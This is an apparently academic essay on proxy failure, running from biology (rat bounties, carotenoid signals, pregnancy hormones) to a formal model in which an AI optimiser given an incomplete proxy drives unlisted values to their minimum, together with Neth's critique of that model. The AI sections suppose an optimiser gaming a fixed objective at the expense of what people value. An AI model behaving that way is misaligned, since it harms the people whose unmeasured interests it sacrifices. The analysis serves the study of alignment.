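Sensors also rarely register the further effect directly. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why a system that pursues a complex aim almost always has to use a proxy. It can't observe the aim directly, it can't predict every consequence of an action, and it has to rank its options on a single scale to choose consistently. The limits on observation and prediction support the argument from sensing. The need to rank options supports it less, because a single scale could in principle be the right one.

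### Common divergence

Nobody seems to have surveyed control systems to find out how often they reach their goals without serving their functions, and the experiments with divers and insects were not designed to show this.

We have good reason to expect goals and functions to agree in most cases. Selection tends to keep an animal's goals in line with their functions, and an animal that learns can give up behaviour that doesn't benefit it. Manufacturers test their products, and customers return the ones that don't work. But this agreement results from evolution, learning and design, and doesn't follow from the meanings of "goal" and "function". A biologist who knows the goal of a behaviour therefore has a good clue to its function but still has to check.

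Selection need not remove every mismatch between goal and function. Suppose a misleading cue reduces an animal's number of offspring by 0.5% on average, and growing a sense organ that would correct the mistake reduces it by 1%. Selection will favour the animal that goes on making the mistake. John and colleagues similarly argue that a poor proxy can be efficient when better information takes a lot of resources to obtain.

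Conditions can also change faster than selection can respond. For example, the human tendency to put on weight easily once helped people store energy for an uncertain future, but it can be harmful where food is always plentiful.

In most control systems, the goal and the function are probably different outcomes that nearly always occur together. This is a guess from general principles, and researchers have to measure each system to find out how often one occurs without the other.

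### Growing divergence: what selection does to a proxy

In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for dead ones. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed tailless rats running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

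John and colleagues call this *proxy failure*, meaning that the link between a proxy and the underlying aim weakens once a person or process rewards or selects for the proxy. In their terms, the colonial government is the *regulator* and the residents are the *agents*. They call the regulator's underlying aim its "goal", but in biological cases it is usually closer to a function. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail need not have a goal about the fitness of her chicks.

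They argue that two conditions together put pressure on a proxy:

1. The regulator rewards or selects agents according to the proxy, and this has consequences for the agents.
2. The situation is complex enough that agents can raise the proxy in ways that don't serve the aim equally well.

In Hanoi, killing a wild rat produced a tail and reduced the number of rats. People could also get tails by cutting them off live rats and releasing the rats, which did not reduce the number, or by breeding rats, which increased it. Blocking a drain might have kept rats out but would have earned nothing. The bounty favoured whatever produced the most tails for the least effort. As people turned to breeding, a tail became weaker evidence that the city had one fewer rat.

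Goal and function can differ without anyone intending it. Many female birds and fish prefer males with more red, orange or yellow colouring, which is often a sign of health because it comes from carotenoid pigments. Because selection favoured males that looked redder, some male fish have evolved the ability to make other red pigments, which may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment.

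### What limits proxy failure

Selection can also repair a proxy. If a female's preference for red leads her to poor mates, she will have weaker offspring than a female who uses a more reliable sign. Selection on males for their colour tends to make colour less informative, but selection on females through their offspring favours better ways of choosing. Selection can therefore widen or narrow the gap between goal and function. John and colleagues say that selection on the regulator limits proxy failure, and that proxy failure can be persistent and far-reaching where regulators face few constraints, as in some human institutions.

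Some proxies are also hard to fake because they have a close causal link to what they indicate. For example, fish can't easily stop releasing the bile salt that *Daphnia* use to detect them.

A proxy can rise without becoming useless. If every student's grades go up by the same amount, the grades still rank the students correctly. A regulator may also tolerate some loss of accuracy.

Larger systems can restrain the smaller ones inside them. Suppose a sales department rewards its staff for the number of phone calls they make, and they respond by keeping calls too short to sell anything. The department's revenue falls, so its managers have a reason to change the reward. If they don't, the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade. The restraint depends on the pressure at the top being a good guide to what matters, and they point out that a company's profits can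 rise while its pollution harms other people.

Their evidence comes from government, business, ecology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, but they chose the examples because they fit the pattern, so the collection can't show how often rewarding a proxy makes it a worse proxy. They acknowledge that their hypothesis about complexity still needs rigorous testing, and that it is unclear what a single formal model of all these cases would look like.

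### Two controllers and two points of view

One commentator on the article proposes that proxy failure involves two adaptive controllers acting on each other. An adaptive controller changes its own settings as conditions change. In proxy failure, the other system adjusts to what the controller does, which changes what the signal indicates. For example, the bounty changed what residents did, which changed what a tail indicated. A faulty sensor, by contrast, only misinforms the controller.

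This description helps separate proxy failure from the simpler cases. A lamp beside a thermostat makes the reading misleading, but it doesn't adapt to the thermostat, and the reading gets no worse the longer the thermostat runs. The same is true of the lamp that an insect circles. These lamps seem to be counterexamples to the commentator's suggestion that mutual adjustment of this kind occurs in all real, natural processes. Many control systems regulate something that doesn't respond to selection or reward, so proxy failure can't occur in them.

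The same commentator objects that "failure" depends on one's point of view. Addictive drugs make the brain overvalue taking them by acting on its dopamine system, which helps estimate how valuable an action is. This is a failure relative to the person's long-term aims, but the dopamine system is working as it should, and a person who is happy to be addicted might not see a failure.

John and colleagues accept much of this, since they say that identifying a proxy failure requires specifying an aim at a particular level. Their example is the sweetener aspartame, which tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Sweetness is a proxy for nutritional value, so aspartame undermines the function of taste receptors. But someone who wants to eat less sugar chooses aspartame because it tastes sweet without providing much nutritional value.

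The point of view affects only whether "failure" is the right word. Once someone has specified an aim, it is a question of fact whether the proxy has become a worse guide to it. Sweetness becomes a less reliable sign of calories after aspartame goes on sale, whether or not people welcome the change.

Another objection is that some aims are too vague to measure precisely. Fernández-Dols (2024) argues in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* that most proxies try to turn an abstract aim with several meanings into a supposedly precise measure, which is impossible. Whether people call such a proxy a success depends on how willing a society is to maintain the illusion that it has achieved the aim. This is a serious problem for a measure of good education, but much less of one for a diver's blood oxygen, which an experimenter can measure directly.

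In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, their reply to the commentaries, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) conclude that responses from so many disciplines confirmed their main proposition that the different cases reflect one core phenomenon. The commentaries show that people in many fields recognise the pattern, but this recognition is not a test of whether one mechanism produces it. The lamps show that a proxy can mislead a controller without any such mechanism.

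### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show which assumptions lead from an imperfect proxy to a bad outcome. In the model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but can only give a robot a proxy that covers some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot may take any route that eventually maximizes the proxy.

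A small example comes from a reassessment of the model by the philosopher Sven Neth. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines that only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter. The true value of a state is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Resources limit the possible states to those where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

and neither x nor y can be below 0. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a value of 6.64.

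Suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a value of 4. The optimiser can raise x to 4 without changing y, because 2⁴ + 2² = 20, and this raises the value to 6. After that, every increase in x requires lowering y. The proxy reaches its maximum when y is 0 and x is about 4.25, because 2ˣ is then 19. In this last stretch, x rises by about 0.25 and y falls by 2, so the value drops from 6 to about 4.25.

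Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if an optimiser settles at a final state, every attribute that its proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce one of those attributes slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

But the value can end higher than it started even when a neglected attribute reaches its minimum. In the example, it goes from 4 to 4.25. To get a stronger result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. For any level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a set that includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. They show that optimising any incomplete proxy will then eventually push the value below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

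The proviso about the minimum makes a large difference. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, the optimiser would push it to −10, even though this would raise x only from about 4.25 to 4.32.

| Start | Lowest possible y | Value at the start | Value when the proxy is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| x = 3, y = 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| x = 3, y = 3 | −10 | 6 | −5.68 |

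### Which assumptions matter

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. It is too weak to show that optimising a proxy makes things worse than they were, because the minimum may prevent much harm, as in the top row of the table. It is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Rescaling the value in the example so that it always lies between 0 and 1 would make compactness fail, but it would not change which states are better than others, and an optimiser starting from x = 3 and y = 3 would still make things worse.

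He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance:* in every best possible state, at least one neglected attribute is above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy can't produce the best possible state.
- *Actual Balance:* at least one neglected attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

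Minimal Balance holds in every row of the table. Actual Balance holds for a start at x = 3 and y = 3, since that state is worth 6 and no state with y at its minimum is worth more than 4.25. It fails for a start at x = 2 and y = 2, where the optimiser improves on the starting state. Neth also measures the loss relative to the best possible state, much as control engineers do. With the minimum at 0, this loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, from either start.

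Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires that running down a neglected attribute would make things worse than they are now. The mathematics then shows that the optimiser will run it down. Neth thinks the condition is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. But the condition has to be checked in each case, and it is least likely to hold where things are already bad.

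The bad outcome therefore follows from four assumptions: the proxy is fixed and leaves something out, the neglected attributes compete with the proxy for resources, the optimiser raises the proxy as high as possible, and the neglected attributes matter enough. Without competition for resources, the optimiser may have no reason to reduce the neglected attributes.

The result doesn't depend on whether the optimiser is a machine or on how it searches. The proxy also doesn't have to be one of the things that matter. If only x mattered, and y were the proxy because the two had usually risen and fallen together, the optimiser would still drive x to its minimum.

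The results also concern the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm begins. In the example, most of the increase in the proxy was beneficial.

### Preventing the bad outcome

Changing one of the assumptions can remove the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the optimiser has to keep every neglected attribute constant and the proxy values the other attributes correctly. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, such an optimiser would stop at x = 4 and y = 2, with a value of 6. However, it is hard to make an optimiser preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

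They also consider a human who regularly gives the robot a new proxy. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy a great deal of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, new proxies do help, and the human should choose the attributes that currently provide the most value for the resources they use. At x = 4 and y = 2, a small amount of resources produces four times as much beauty as happiness, so the proxy should switch to beauty.

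Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers the simpler rule of stopping when things start to get worse. In the example, this rule would mean stopping at a value of 6. But the harm may appear late or have another cause, so even this rule requires information that people often lack.

Another remedy is to pursue many proxies at once. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, point out that the brain's hypothalamus has separate circuits for aims such as feeding, drinking and mating. Each aim is a proxy for evolutionary fitness, and they approximate it better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction. This fits the model, because an attribute with its own proxy is no longer neglected. But as Neth notes, a set of proxies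 can still leave out something that nobody can measure.

### Regulators and maximisers

Most control systems in biology and engineering hold a signal at a set-point, whereas the optimiser in the model pushes it as high as possible. Suppose a controller in Neth's example raises x from 2 to 3 and holds it there. Keeping x at 3 uses 8 of the 20 units of resources, which leaves enough for any y up to about 3.58. So y doesn't have to fall, and if it stays at 2, the value rises from 4 to 5.

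A very high set-point removes this protection. Holding x at 4.2 uses more than 18 of the 20 units, so y can't be above about 0.7 and the value can't exceed 4.9. So the model gives no reason to expect a thermostat set to 21 °C to use up everything else its owner values, but the fuel needed to maintain 40 °C might well use up the food budget.

Set-points can also rise over time when the system sending the signal adapts. John and colleagues describe how this seems to have happened during pregnancy in primates and horses. Mothers originally used one of their own hormones as a sign of whether an early embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers then evolved to require more of the hormone, and embryos to produce more, until the amounts became enormous.
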